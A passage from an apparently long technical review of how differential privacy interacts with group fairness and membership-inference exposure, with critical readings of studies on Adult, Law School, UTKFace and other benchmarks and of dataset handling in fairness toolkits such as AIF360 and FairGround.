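and otherwise reports one of the other values at random, where k is the number of possible values. For sex, with two values, a person tells the truth 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 52% of the time at ε = 0.1, which is close to a coin toss. If people report sex, race and marital status as a single combined answer, there are 70 possible combinations in Adult, and the true one survives only 4% of the time at ε = 1.

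Makhlouf and colleagues trained random forests on the altered records, tested them on unaltered ones, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They used income thresholds of $10,000, $26,000 and $50,000, so they must have had incomes in dollars. Adult lacks these, although the number of rows they report, 32,561, matches its training set.

The noise added in private training reduced accuracy more for women when the income threshold was $10,000 or $26,000, and more for men when it was $50,000. Predicting the more common label is wrong more often for women at $10,000, where most people earn more than the threshold, and more often for men at $50,000. The explanation is less clear at $26,000, where about half the people are on each side.

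In most cases, noise narrowed the gaps in positive predictions, true positive rates and false positive rates. Altering several attributes narrowed them faster than altering sex alone, because marital status and other columns also reveal sex. But gaps in accuracy and precision often stayed the same or widened. In one case, with the threshold at $10,000, false positive rates were almost equal before noise was added and diverged afterward. Because private training can narrow or widen a gap, it is riskier for a model that is already fair.

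Race may follow a similar pattern. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward the Tradeoffs between Privacy, Fairness and Utility in Federated Learning*, trained models on Adult across several participants, who kept their own records and shared only model updates. They first applied fairness constraints, which gave white and Black people about the same accuracy, and then added noise. Accuracy rose but the racial gap widened, which they attributed to noise weakening the constraints. On Adult, however, even a constant predictor is much more accurate for Black people than for white people. Equal accuracy is therefore unusual on this dataset, and the wider gap may partly reflect the difference that models normally show without fairness constraints.

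### Training for privacy and fairness together

Some researchers build fairness into private training instead of measuring it afterwards. Cummings and colleagues (2019) proved that no procedure can satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, satisfy equal opportunity exactly and beat a constant classifier. Intuitively, when δ = 0, any model that training could produce from one dataset must also be possible from every other dataset. A useful model that is exactly fair for one population will be unfair for some other, so only a constant classifier is exactly fair for every population. Methods therefore aim to make the gaps between groups small rather than zero.

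Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, add a penalty to the training objective that grows as predictions depend more on group membership. For demographic parity, the penalty is

Σ P(Ŷ, S)² / (P(Ŷ) × P(S)) − 1

where S is the group and the sum covers every combination of prediction and group. It is zero only if all groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. For the twenty people in the first example, where 6 of 10 men and 1 of 10 women received a positive prediction, the penalty is 0.27. A setting called λ determines how much the penalty counts against accuracy. Lowy and colleagues rewrite the penalty so that they can estimate it from small batches, which earlier methods could not do reliably, and add noise to the calculation.

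One study trained logistic regressions on Adult and Credit Default with sex as the sensitive attribute, at ε from 0.5 to 9, and averaged 15 runs for the demographic parity tests. Across its tabular datasets, the demographic parity difference was on average 80% smaller than with an earlier private and fair method at the same accuracy. A reduction of this size can amount to only a few percentage points on Credit Default, where a perfect classifier has a gap of 3.4 points.

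The ε that Lowy and colleagues report also means something different from the ε of DP-SGD. Under their definition, two datasets are neighbors if they differ only in one person's sensitive attribute. The guarantee therefore hides a person's recorded sex but not their income, their occupation, or whether they were in the data. This protection is weak on Adult, because the relationship column lists many people as "Husband" or "Wife". It also requires less noise, since only the fairness penalty uses the sensitive attribute. They point out that other data can still leak, and they show how to extend the method to all columns by adding more noise.

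FairDP, the method by Tran and colleagues, protects whole records and gives each group equal weight. At each step, it makes one copy of the model per group, trains each copy with DP-SGD on only that group's records, and averages the copies. On UTKFace, this gives the "Others" group 20% of the influence instead of 7%. Because each person belongs to only one group, privacy losses do not accumulate across groups.

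Small groups also add more noise. Each group's total receives the same amount of noise, but a small group's total is divided by fewer records, so its average is noisier. With equal sampling rates, the paper's formulas imply that about 63% of the noise variance in the averaged UTKFace model comes from the "Others" group, and about 80% of that in the Adult model comes from the group of women.

Tran and colleagues tested FairDP on Adult, Credit Default and UTKFace at ε from 0.5 to 2. These are their demographic parity differences between men and women on Adult:

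| Method | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9 points |
| DP-SGD with a separate clipping limit for each group | 10 points |
| FairDP, ε = 2 | 2.5 points |
| FairDP, ε = 0.5 | 1.4 points |

They conclude that privacy enhances fairness, since the gap shrinks as ε falls. FairDP was about 4% less accurate than ordinary training. That is a large loss on Adult, where a good model is only about 10 points more accurate than a constant predictor.

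Some of the improvement probably comes from an extra setting in FairDP, which limits the size of the weights in the model's last layer and so keeps its scores close together. When Tran and colleagues tightened this limit from 1.0 to 0.25, the demographic parity difference fell from 2.7 points to zero, but accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.80 to 0.59. At 0.25 the model gave almost everyone the same prediction, which explains the zero difference.

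Tran and colleagues prove an upper limit on the method's gap, called a certificate, which they calculate from the noise. More noise lowers the limit, because random predictions treat all groups alike. But the worst-case formula can be too loose to be useful. With the paper's weight limit of 0.1 and learning rate of 0.005, and with σ = 1, C = 1 and 256 records per group, it guarantees only that the gap is at most 100 points. Tran and colleagues also give a much tighter limit based on the training data, which assumes that new people resemble those in the training set. In their tests, the measured gaps stayed below this tighter limit.

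Differences between the non-private models are another reason for caution. Ordinary training on Adult gave a demographic parity difference of 7.9 points in this paper and 17.1 in the one by Demelius and colleagues. That is a difference of about 9 points, while DP-SGD changed the gap by about 1 point in the experiment that tested its effect most clearly.

### Letting private models vote

Private ensembles add noise to the votes of several models instead of to gradients. The researcher divides the private records into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers vote on the label of each record in a second, public set of unlabelled records, and the researcher adds noise to the vote counts. The researcher then trains a final model, called the student, on the public records with the winning labels. Each private record influences only one teacher, so it can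 change at most one vote on each public record.

Tran and Fioretto studied why private training harms some groups more than others, using Adult, Bank Marketing, Credit Default and UTKFace. One cause is how evenly the teachers' votes split. One Credit Default experiment used 150 teachers and added noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each vote count. If all 150 agree on a client, the noise reverses the result 1.7% of the time, compared with 44% if they split 80 to 70. A group with many borderline cases therefore gets more wrong labels, whatever its size.

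Another cause is the size of the feature values. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is its error multiplied by its features, so people with large feature values move the model more when their label is wrong. On Credit Default, Tran and Fioretto found that clients with large feature values also suffered larger losses from privacy. Using more teachers or penalizing large weights more heavily can reduce the difference between groups, but either change can lower accuracy.

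One remedy is to give the student the noisy share of the teachers' votes instead of the winning label. A split of 80 to 70 becomes 53% and 47%, so a near tie no longer turns into a confident label that is wrong almost half the time. On Credit Default and UTKFace, this reduced the difference in losses between groups without lowering accuracy. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's group.

Tran and Fioretto compare each group's loss with its loss under a student trained by the same teachers without noise. This comparison leaves out the effect of dividing the data among the teachers. With 150 teachers, each one trains on data from at most 200 of the 30,000 clients in Credit Default, including about 44 defaulters. Any harm this does to a small group is already present in the noiseless student, so the total harm from private training could be larger and less equal across groups than their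 figures show.

When private training lowers accuracy more for one group than another, the gap between them widens if that group already had the lower accuracy and narrows if it had the higher. On Adult, the gap widens because men already have the lower accuracy and lose more of it.

### Do these datasets make privacy look cheap?

Tens of thousands of rows and a small model are good conditions for private training. Lowy and colleagues prove a bound on how far their method can end up from a solution, and it grows in proportion to

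√d / (ε × n)

where d is the number of weights and n is the number of rows. Their logistic regression for Adult has about 100 weights and trains on about 36,600 rows. Their network for UTKFace has 1.6 million weights and trains on about 17,800 images. At the same ε, the bound for UTKFace is about 250 times looser. The bound ignores other differences between the tasks and describes the worst case, but the direction agrees with the experiments. Lowy and colleagues used ε between 0.5 and 9 on the tabular data and needed at least 10 to get stable results on UTKFace, where they sorted faces into nine age groups. At ε = 10, one person's data can make a result up to 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly a promise at all. Two earlier methods that they tried on UTKFace mostly gave every face the same label.

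Tran and colleagues trained on UTKFace at ε between 0.5 and 2, but they used a simple network, small gray images and only two classes. Differences in ε between papers that use UTKFace can therefore reflect model size and task difficulty.

Results on the other image datasets that Demelius and colleagues tested also suggest that private training does more harm on image data. At ε = 5, retuned private training lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on Adult but by 6 points on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They had removed about 90% of the 8s from the MNIST training data, and the accuracy gap between 2s and 8s grew from 9 points without privacy to 36 with it. On CelebA, where people wearing glasses were a 7% minority, the gap in gender recognition accuracy between people with and without glasses grew from 5.4 to 9.3 points. Retuning did not narrow either gap.

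Those results are closer to what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found than any result on Adult by sex. Women make up a third of Adult, while the groups that lost most in these experiments made up 7% of the data or less. Researchers could test whether private training harms small groups by comparing smaller groups in Adult, such as Black women with high incomes, but the gaps would be much harder to measure.

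Private training can harm even a small model when there are few rows. By the same bound, a logistic regression trained on 1,000 people instead of Adult's 36,600 would have a guarantee about 37 times looser. At an ε that does almost no harm on Adult, a clinic or local lender with a few thousand records could therefore end up with a model that predicts the most common label for everyone.

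## Are some groups in these data easier to expose than others?

Yes, but when a simple model trains on one of the four tabular datasets, the most and least exposed groups differ by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The gaps are much larger when a model is complex enough to memorize people and a group is small, such as the Law School students who failed the bar exam.

### A guessing game

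Researchers usually measure exposure with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. They run it as a game:

1. A referee trains a model on a set of records.
2. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training data. On tails, the referee picks one that the model has never seen.
3. The attacker sees the record and the model's output for it, then guesses heads or tails.

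A blind guess is right half the time. An attacker can do better because a model's loss, a measure of its error, is usually smaller on records it trained on. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a set threshold.

The attacker's advantage is 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1. It is 0 for blind guessing, 4 points for an attacker who is right 52% of the time, and 100 points for one who is always right. A group's privacy risk is the average advantage over its members, and the privacy gap is the highest group risk minus the lowest.

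Being in a dataset can itself be sensitive. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) gives the example of data on reoffending, where membership reveals that a person has committed a crime.

Equal privacy protection is separate from equal outcomes. A lender's model could approve men and women at the same rate and still reveal more about which women were in its training data than which men. One can improve while the other worsens. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the privacy of their UTKFace gender classifier from ε = 10 to ε = 1, the privacy gap between ethnic groups fell from 1.19 to 0.24 points, but the equal opportunity difference rose from 6.6 to 15.0 points.

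### How a fairness constraint can expose people

Chang and Shokri trained decision trees on Law School, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, first without constraints and then with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which enforced equalized odds on the training data. Their attacker used a separate loss threshold for each combination of group and outcome. These are the results for Law School by race, before and after the constraint:

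| Students | Share of data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attacker's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, failed | 2.7% | 43.4% → 54.3% | 10.8% → 11.8% | 71.1% → 81.8% |
| Non-white, failed | 2.3% | 70.1% → 54.5% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 72.6% → 74.5% |
| Non-white, passed | 13.5% | 99.0% → 99.6% | 92.2% → 94.0% | 54.1% → 55.5% |
| White, passed | 81.5% | 99.8% → 99.7% | 98.6% → 98.1% | 51.0% → 51.5% |

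The constraint forced the tree to recognize the same share of failures among white and non-white students. For white students who failed, accuracy rose by 11 points on the training data but by only one point on new students. Most of the training gain came from memorizing about 225 students, which made them easier for the attacker to identify.

Chang and Shokri conclude that fairness reduces the privacy of "unprivileged subgroups", but they use that term for whichever combination of group and outcome the ordinary model classifies worst. Here that means white students who failed. Non-white students who failed also became slightly more exposed, and the model classified fewer of them correctly than before.

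In Bank Marketing, the most exposed people were subscribers under 25, who make up 0.7% of the data. The attacker's success on them rose from 64.5% to 70.7%.

The model's complexity affected the attacker's accuracy more than the constraint did. The trees in the table had at most 10 levels. With 5 levels, the attacker's guesses about white students who failed were right 56.1% of the time without the constraint and 58.3% with it. With 15 levels, the figures were 87.4% and 95.5%.

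The choice of fairness method also affects how exposed a group is. On synthetic data, adjusting the finished model's decisions, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, lowered the attacker's success on the worst-served people from 63.9% to 55%. This adjustment made the model worse for a better-served group, which doesn't require memorizing anyone.

### Audits that find a gap where there is none

Chang and Shokri chose the thresholds that worked best, which requires knowing who was in the training data. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) showed that this exaggerates the risk for small groups. They tested the attack on a fake training procedure that returned the same classifier whatever data it received, so the classifier could not reveal anything about the training data. In a copy of Chang and Shokri's synthetic setup, the attack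 still showed an advantage of about 4 points for a group of 50 people, because with so few people some threshold will separate members from non-members by luck.

Kulynych and colleagues think Chang and Shokri's main conclusion still holds, because the error should affect the ordinary and constrained models alike and cancel out in the comparison. But the risk levels in the table are probably too high for the small groups.

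On Adult, Kulynych and colleagues then used an attack without this flaw, which takes each group's average training loss as the threshold. They trained 200 models of each kind on random halves of the data and compared five racial groups.

| Model | Average advantage over everyone | Evidence that groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.09 points | None (p = 0.32) |
| Neural network, 8 hidden units | 0.41 points | Strong (p < 0.0001) |
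| Neural network, 32 hidden units | 1.14 points | Strong (p < 0.0001) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if all the groups were equally exposed. The logistic regression's average advantage had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across models, more than four times the average. In the neural networks, the gaps involved small groups such as Asian-Pacific Islanders (1,303 people) and "Other" (353 people).

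Differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage for every group, and therefore the gap too. When δ = 0, the limit is

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

ε-differential privacy caps the gap between a membership inference attack's true and false positive rates at 46 percentage points when ε = 1. The cap is above 99.9 points when ε = 10, so researchers have to measure any protection that people get at that value.

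### A threshold for every person

Yang and colleagues argue that a shared threshold understates the risk. Suppose a model's loss is near 0.3 for most people, but for one unusual person it is 2.0 if the model trained on their record and 2.5 if it did not. An attacker who uses a shared threshold of 0.5 always guesses that this person was not in the data and is right only half the time, but one who uses a threshold of 2.2 set for this person is always right.

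Finding a personal threshold takes many models trained with and without that person. At 400 models each, auditing all 45,222 people in the cleaned Adult file would take about 18 million models. The cheaper audit by Yang and colleagues tests everyone at once:

1. Toss a coin for every record.
2. Train one model on the records that came up heads and another on the rest.
3. Repeat 200 times, which gives 400 models. Each record is in the training data of exactly half of them.
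4. For each record, find the threshold that best separates its 200 losses as a member from its 200 losses as a non-member.

The less computationally intensive audit was checked against the full one on 600 of MNIST's handwritten digits. The attacker's average success differed by less than one percentage point, and the differences did not vary significantly between digits. Results for single images varied much more, so the less intensive audit is better suited to groups than to individuals.

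On MNIST, treating each digit as a group, the choice of audit changed the conclusion about private training:

| Audit | Privacy gap, ordinary training | Privacy gap, DP-SGD at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 2.45 points | 2.63 points |
| One threshold per group | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |
| One threshold per record | 4.92 points | 3.54 points |

Private training narrowed the gap when the audit used personal thresholds, but seemed to widen it slightly when the audit used a single threshold. Neither result contradicts the theory of Kulynych and colleagues, which only sets an upper limit on the gap, and both are well within that limit. Yang and colleagues argue that the widening does contradict the theory, and they take this as a sign that the older audits are unreliable.

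An audit that reports higher risk is not necessarily better either. The personal thresholds also depend on knowing who was in the training data, so even if a record's 400 losses were pure noise, the best threshold would show an advantage of about 6 points on average. The full audit used as the check has the same problem. This false advantage is about the same for every record, whatever the size of its group, so most of it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's risk from another's.

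### A separate clipping limit for each group

Yang and colleagues also found that groups with larger gradients during training tended to be more exposed. They therefore adjusted DP-SGD, which normally clips every record's gradient to the same limit C. Their version gives each group its own limit:

C × min(2, length of the batch's average gradient / length of the group's average gradient)

If C is 10, a group whose average gradient is twice as long as the batch's gets a limit of 5, and one whose average is half as long gets 20. The noise must hide the largest contribution that anyone could make, so it now has to match a limit of 20. This may be why the method costs some accuracy on images. (The printed formula divides by the group's size in the whole dataset. Taken literally, that would give almost every group the maximum limit, so the code presumably uses the group's size in the batch.)

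They tested the method on all five datasets and MNIST, using logistic regression for the tabular data and small convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, for the images. The table gives the privacy gap in points, averaged over five runs, with the model's accuracy in brackets. Both private methods used ε = 10.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | Adjusted DP-SGD |
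|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.42 (85.0%) | 0.27 (84.9%) | 0.16 (84.9%) |
| Law School, race | 0.90 (89.8%) | 0.59 (89.7%) | 0.43 (89.6%) |
| Bank Marketing, marital status | 0.26 (89.9%) | 0.19 (89.9%) | 0.13 (89.9%) |
| Credit Default, sex | 0.20 (81.8%) | 0.14 (81.8%) | 0.08 (81.8%) |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 1.75 (85.9%) | 1.19 (86.8%) | 0.74 (84.6%) |
| MNIST, digit | 4.92 (95.9%) | 3.54 (94.5%) | 2.92 (92.6%) |

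The adjusted method had the smallest gap on every dataset. On the tabular data it lost almost no accuracy, but on each image dataset it was about 2 points less accurate than DP-SGD. Yang and colleagues also write that DP-SGD itself lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the image data. On UTKFace, however, accuracy rose by 0.9 points in their own figures, and the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 between runs.

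At ε = 1, the adjusted method narrowed the gap on all four tabular datasets but not on UTKFace, where the gap was 0.27 points, compared with 0.24 for DP-SGD. This was also the only setting in which it raised the risk for a particular group. The wider gap may be due to chance, because the adjusted method's gap had a standard deviation of 0.10 points.

The results at ε = 1 also raise the question of whether the tabular data need the adjustment at all:

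| Dataset | Adjusted DP-SGD, ε = 10 | Ordinary DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.16 (84.9%) | 0.20 (84.8%) |
| Law School | 0.43 (89.6%) | 0.39 (89.6%) |
| Bank Marketing | 0.13 (89.9%) | 0.14 (90.0%) |
| Credit Default | 0.08 (81.8%) | 0.08 (81.7%) |

Lowering ε to 1 narrowed the gaps about as much as the adjustment did, with nearly the same accuracy and a far stronger privacy guarantee for everyone. The adjustment is more useful on UTKFace, where ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 1 had a gap of only 0.24 points but was about 5 points less accurate than at ε = 10.

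Equalizing protection across groups did not reliably make outcomes more equal. At ε = 1, the adjusted method had a larger equal opportunity difference than DP-SGD on Adult (12.9 points against 10.5) and a smaller one on UTKFace (13.7 against 15.0). Most such gaps between the two methods were within the variation between runs.

### What can a gap of half a point prove?

A gap of 0.42 points on Adult is too small to notice in practice. An attacker who made 10,000 guesses about each sex would make about 21 more correct guesses for one than for the other.

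The gap is still probably real, since it is about ten times its standard deviation between runs (0.04 points). The reductions on Adult and Law School are also larger than the variation between runs. The reduction on Credit Default is less clear, because the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.14 points under DP-SGD, but the standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.05.

The published standard deviations may also be too small. The paper reports two different gaps for the adjusted method on UTKFace at ε = 10, 0.74 and 0.59 points, each with a standard deviation of 0.07. The five runs use the same people, so the standard deviation does not show how much the gap would change with a different sample.

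A small privacy gap, like a small fairness gap, can also mean that a model has learned little. On Law School, the ordinary model is less than one percentage point more accurate than a constant predictor, which would have a privacy gap of zero.

### The smallest groups in newer tests

Larger gaps appear when researchers split people by outcome as well as group. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) did this for Bank Marketing, Law School and four other datasets, using three attacks and several kinds of model. The smallest groups were consistently the most exposed. The paper's explanation is that if a model learns about a group mainly from that group's own records, one person among 100 has ten times the influence of one among 1,000.

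This is plausible, and Kulynych and colleagues also found more exposure in smaller groups on synthetic data, using an attack that does not favor small groups. The size of the gaps is less certain. Suleymanov and colleagues argue that the gaps are real because their results varied little over 20 runs and their attacks agreed. But two of their three attacks use the threshold that turned out to work best, and the resulting error would recur in every run.

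They also found that fairness methods do not always raise the risk. Agarwal and colleagues' method raised it in Chang and Shokri's decision trees but lowered it in random forests. Overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 points of the original, but accuracy for individual groups shifted by up to 33 points.

Private training left the attacker close to random guessing for nearly every group, but it made models much less accurate for some. In one test on Bank Marketing, it cut a random forest's accuracy on clients who subscribed by 55 points for those under 25 and by 43 points for older ones, to below 5% for both. The private forest protected both age groups equally, but it predicted that almost every client would refuse, so a bank could not have used it to find subscribers.

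### Secrets that anyone can download

A more basic limitation of all these experiments is that the records are already public. Yang and colleagues link to the files they used, so an attacker could find out whether someone was in Adult by searching it. Suleymanov and colleagues defend their attacks as harmless partly because they used public benchmarks and did not target any real system.

Researchers therefore simulate the privacy risk by hiding part of a public file from an imaginary attacker and measuring how much the model reveals. This is a fair way to compare training methods because it measures how strongly one person's record affects a model, but it does not measure how much harm a leak would do. The attacker needs a person's full record to make a guess, and on Adult a correct guess would reveal only that the person took part in a survey in 1994.

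Small gaps on these files also do not mean that gaps would be small on sensitive data. Kulynych and colleagues ran the same tests on 50,000 Texas hospital records with about ten times as many features as Adult. The attacker's average advantage against logistic regression was 1.4 points, 15 times as much as on Adult. Against the larger neural network, it was 6.6 points, and almost every pair of racial groups differed significantly in exposure.

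## Can results from different papers and datasets be compared?

Results from different papers can differ even when the dataset, task and type of model have the same names. For logistic regression on Adult, Le Quy and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.6%, and Ding and colleagues report 85%.

### Six points between two logistic regressions

The difference is large for Adult, where a constant predictor is right about three quarters of the time. The weaker model made about 14% fewer errors than the constant predictor, and the stronger one made about 38% fewer. The researchers could have split the training and test data differently, used different rows or features, or prepared the columns differently.

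The split cannot explain the gap. Le Quy and colleagues tested on 30% of the cleaned file, about 13,570 people, so their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, and the gap is 18 times that. Deleting incomplete records also matters little, because it changes the constant predictor's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The papers give less detail about the features and how they were prepared. Le Quy and colleagues describe their measures and their 70:30 split, but not how they encoded or rescaled the columns. Ding and colleagues describe their model as "a standard logistic regression model" and do not list its features or their split. For a separate experiment, they gave every category its own yes/no column and rescaled all the columns to the same spread.

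Both steps can matter a great deal to a logistic regression. Capital gains in Adult run up to 99,999 and education levels only up to 16, so not rescaling them could have hurt training, as it may have on Credit Default. If a researcher numbers the 14 occupations from 1 to 14 instead of giving each its own column, the model must treat occupation 14 as "more" than occupation 1. Poor preparation is therefore the most likely cause. Le Quy and colleagues published their code, so anyone could rerun it to test this. The logistic regressions that Yang and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues trained on Adult also reached about 85%, so 78.6% is the unusual figure.

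The choice of figure matters because Le Quy and colleagues offer their results as a baseline for future studies. Suppose a new fairness method reaches 80% accuracy on Adult with a small gap between men and women. It would appear to improve on their baseline in both accuracy and fairness, but it would be five points less accurate than the other logistic regressions.

### What papers leave out

Missing details of this kind are common. In their 2024 audit, Simson and colleagues treated each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, which gave 280 experiments in 142 papers. They searched the paper, its supplement and its code, and looked online for code that the paper did not mention. In the 262 experiments that predicted an outcome, they then asked whether a reader could work out three things:

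- The features were unclear in half of the experiments. In 98 the information was missing, and in another 34 someone who knew the dataset would have had to guess.
- The outcome was unclear in 41 experiments (16%).
- The sensitive attribute was unclear in 23 (9%).

Code was available for 108 of the 280 experiments, or 39%. Simson and colleagues did not count code that included a new method but not the experiments that tested it. This rule is strict but right for anyone trying to reproduce a result.

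A well-documented experiment can still be wrong. Of 22 papers that used German Credit, ten reported taking each person's sex from a column that does not contain the information needed to determine it. Readers can detect this mistake only if a paper describes its columns.

The papers in the audit date from 2014 to June 2021. Simson and colleagues also looked at fairness papers from two 2023 conferences and found that eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same as in the audit. Adult still led with 13 uses, ahead of the newer census data from Ding and colleagues with 10. Law School had four, Bank Marketing three and Credit Default two. They conclude that data practices have largely stayed the same. But for the 2023 papers they checked only which datasets and sensitive attributes researchers used, not whether researchers described their features or shared their code, so documentation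 may have improved since 2021.

### What happens to the small groups

COMPAS, the data on Florida defendants, records six racial categories. Of the 69 papers in the audit that used it, 59 gave enough information to show what they did with race:

| Treatment of the six categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Kept everyone in their original category | 1 |
| Merged some categories | 20 |
| Deleted the people in some categories | 38 |

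The 59 papers treated race in eight different ways, and 53 of them ended up with only two groups. The most common choice was to keep only Black and white defendants. Only the one paper that kept all the data left Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

These choices change the result as well as the population. On Law School, merging all non-white students into one group shrinks the gap in first-attempt pass rates from 30.5 points to 20.1, and comparing Black students with everyone else gives 28.9. A paper could report any of these figures as the racial gap.

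There are practical reasons to simplify sensitive attributes. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers do it partly because many fairness methods are easier to apply to two groups, and partly because methods are easier to rank on two groups. Very small groups also give unreliable rates. Simson and colleagues propose keeping these groups and reporting how uncertain each rate is, because deleting them avoids the uncertainty only by excluding people from the research. The same research group also had to simplify when it later built FairGround. Some of the methods it tested accept only two groups, so its experiments divided every sensitive attribute into a majority and a minority.

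### Which Adult does a toolkit load?

Many researchers load their data through a software library, so the library's default settings determine some of these choices. The two best-known libraries load Adult differently. Fairlearn returns all 48,842 rows with 14 features. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) removes the 3,620 rows with missing values, drops the survey weight and reduces race to white and non-white.

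Other libraries have different versions of Adult. The R package mlr3fairness supplies training and test files that together have 271 more rows than AIF360 keeps, according to its documentation page, *Adult Dataset*. Another R package, fairml, has a copy of Kohavi's data without the test part. The Julia package Fairness.jl lists only the 32,561 training rows, including incomplete records, in its *Fairness Datasets*.

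| Source | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 48,842 | 14 |
| AIF360, default | 45,222 | 13 |
| AIF360, numeric columns only | 48,842 | 5 |
| mlr3fairness | 45,493 | 13 |
| Fairness.jl | 32,561 | 14 |
| FairGround | 32,560 | 14 |
| fairml | 30,162 | 13 |

The third row of the table has more people even though AIF360 was asked for fewer columns. All of Adult's missing values are in text columns, so once the library drops those columns, there are no incomplete rows to remove.

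FairGround has one person fewer than the training part. It also has one row fewer than Le Quy and colleagues report for Communities and Crime (1,993 instead of 1,994). These files have no header row, so the software probably read the first record as column names. Losing one person is harmless, but the discrepancy in Law School is larger and harder to explain. FairGround's version is named after Le Quy and colleagues but has 18,692 rows, while their survey reports 20,798.

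Results on Bank Marketing can depend on which library a researcher uses, and on its version. Fairlearn loads the 45,211-row file with 16 features. One of AIF360's two loaders lists the day of the week, which is a feature of the smaller file, among its columns and treats "unknown" as a missing value. In version 0.4.0 of AIF360, that loader put everyone aged 25 or over in the privileged group. AIF360's current documentation limits the group to ages 25 to 59, following the survey by Le Quy and colleagues. Updating the software therefore moves a 65-year-old client out of the privileged group, even if the researcher's own code stays the same.

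The other loader in AIF360 keeps all 45,211 Bank Marketing rows by default, but only 7,842 remain if the user chooses to drop incomplete ones. So many rows are incomplete probably because the outcome of the previous campaign is "unknown" for every client the bank had not contacted before. Dropping incomplete rows removes 7% of Adult but 83% of Bank Marketing, and leaves only Bank Marketing clients who had been contacted before.

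### Seven methods on 136 scenarios

If one research team prepares all the data and runs all the methods, most of these differences disappear. Simson and colleagues did this in October 2025 with FairGround. Its 44 datasets include Adult, Bank Marketing, Credit Default and Law School, but not UTKFace, because it contains only tabular data. The 44 datasets come from 22 sources, since each version is counted separately, including four of Bank Marketing, four of German Credit and ten extracts from the newer census survey.

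A scenario is one dataset combined with one choice of sensitive attribute, such as Adult with race. If a dataset had fewer than four sensitive attributes, Simson and colleagues also combined them in pairs, which gave 136 scenarios in all. They tested seven fairness methods. Two change the data before training:

- Learning fair representations re-encodes each record to hide the group.
- The disparate impact remover adjusts feature columns so that their values look alike across groups.

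Four work during training:

- Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess the group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the guesses succeed.
- GerryFair looks for unfairness in many overlapping subgroups.
- Grid search reduction is a version of the method by Agarwal and colleagues.
- The meta-algorithm can enforce a range of fairness measures.

The seventh method adjusts the decisions of a finished model. With an ordinary logistic regression for comparison and five random splits of each dataset, this makes

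136 scenarios × 8 models × 5 splits = 5,440 trained models

The rankings varied greatly from scenario to scenario. Learning fair representations, grid search reduction and adversarial debiasing tended to do well, but no method was consistently the best. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for fairness.

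Simson and colleagues found that many of the methods scored almost the same as the ordinary model. They counted a difference of 0.01 or less as no real change. A chart in the paper shows a large bar of such cases, which they describe as scenarios where popular fairness methods are ineffective, but they do not say how many there were.

"Ineffective" may be too harsh for some of these. A method cannot reduce a gap that is already close to zero, and on Credit Default even a perfect classifier has a gap of only 3.4 points between men and women. The limit of 0.01 also allows far fewer changed predictions in small datasets than in large ones. FairGround's smallest file, on promotions in a fire department, has 118 people. If about 35 of them are in the test data, in groups of roughly 15 and 20, changing one person's prediction moves a group's positive rate by five to seven points, so "no real change"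 there means essentially no changed predictions. In the largest file, with 3.2 million people, thousands of predictions could change within the same limit.

### Does a wider collection find better methods?

Simson and colleagues compared FairGround with the datasets in earlier work by checking which methods ever came first in each collection. The table lists the methods that never came first on either fairness measure.

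| Datasets | Methods that never came first |
|---|---|
| Adult, COMPAS and German Credit | Disparate impact remover, GerryFair, the adjustment after training |
| Five from a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues | GerryFair, the adjustment after training |
| Seven from AIF360 | The adjustment after training |
| Five from the 2024 benchmark ABCFair | Learning fair representations |

A researcher using the datasets in the third row would have discarded the adjustment after training, while one using those in the fourth row would have kept it and discarded learning fair representations. Some of this difference is probably luck. Four methods each came first at least once on only three datasets, so the count must cover individual scenarios or runs, and more of these give each method more chances to come first. With 136 scenarios, seven equally good methods would almost certainly all come first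 at least once.

The same doubt applies to the smaller collections that Simson and colleagues recommend. Their algorithm starts with the scenario whose results agree least with the others, then repeatedly adds the one that agrees least with those already chosen. This is meant to make each test more informative by avoiding repetition. The larger of the two main collections has 22 scenarios, including Law School by gender but not Adult, Bank Marketing or Credit Default.

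However, random noise also makes results disagree. The second scenario the algorithm chose was a heart disease dataset with only 303 rows, so chance has a large effect on every score. The algorithm may therefore have chosen some datasets because they are unusual and others because they are small. Repeating the selection with different random splits would help to separate the two.

### Why it matters whether other columns reveal the group

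Simson and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that predict how well a method will do. For each method, they trained a random forest to predict the change in the fairness score from features of the scenario, such as its size, base rates and share of missing values.

For the equalized odds difference, which here means only the gap in true positive rates, the most important property on average was how easily a model could predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns. This was measured by the AUC of a separate random forest, which is 0.5 when the other columns reveal nothing about that attribute.

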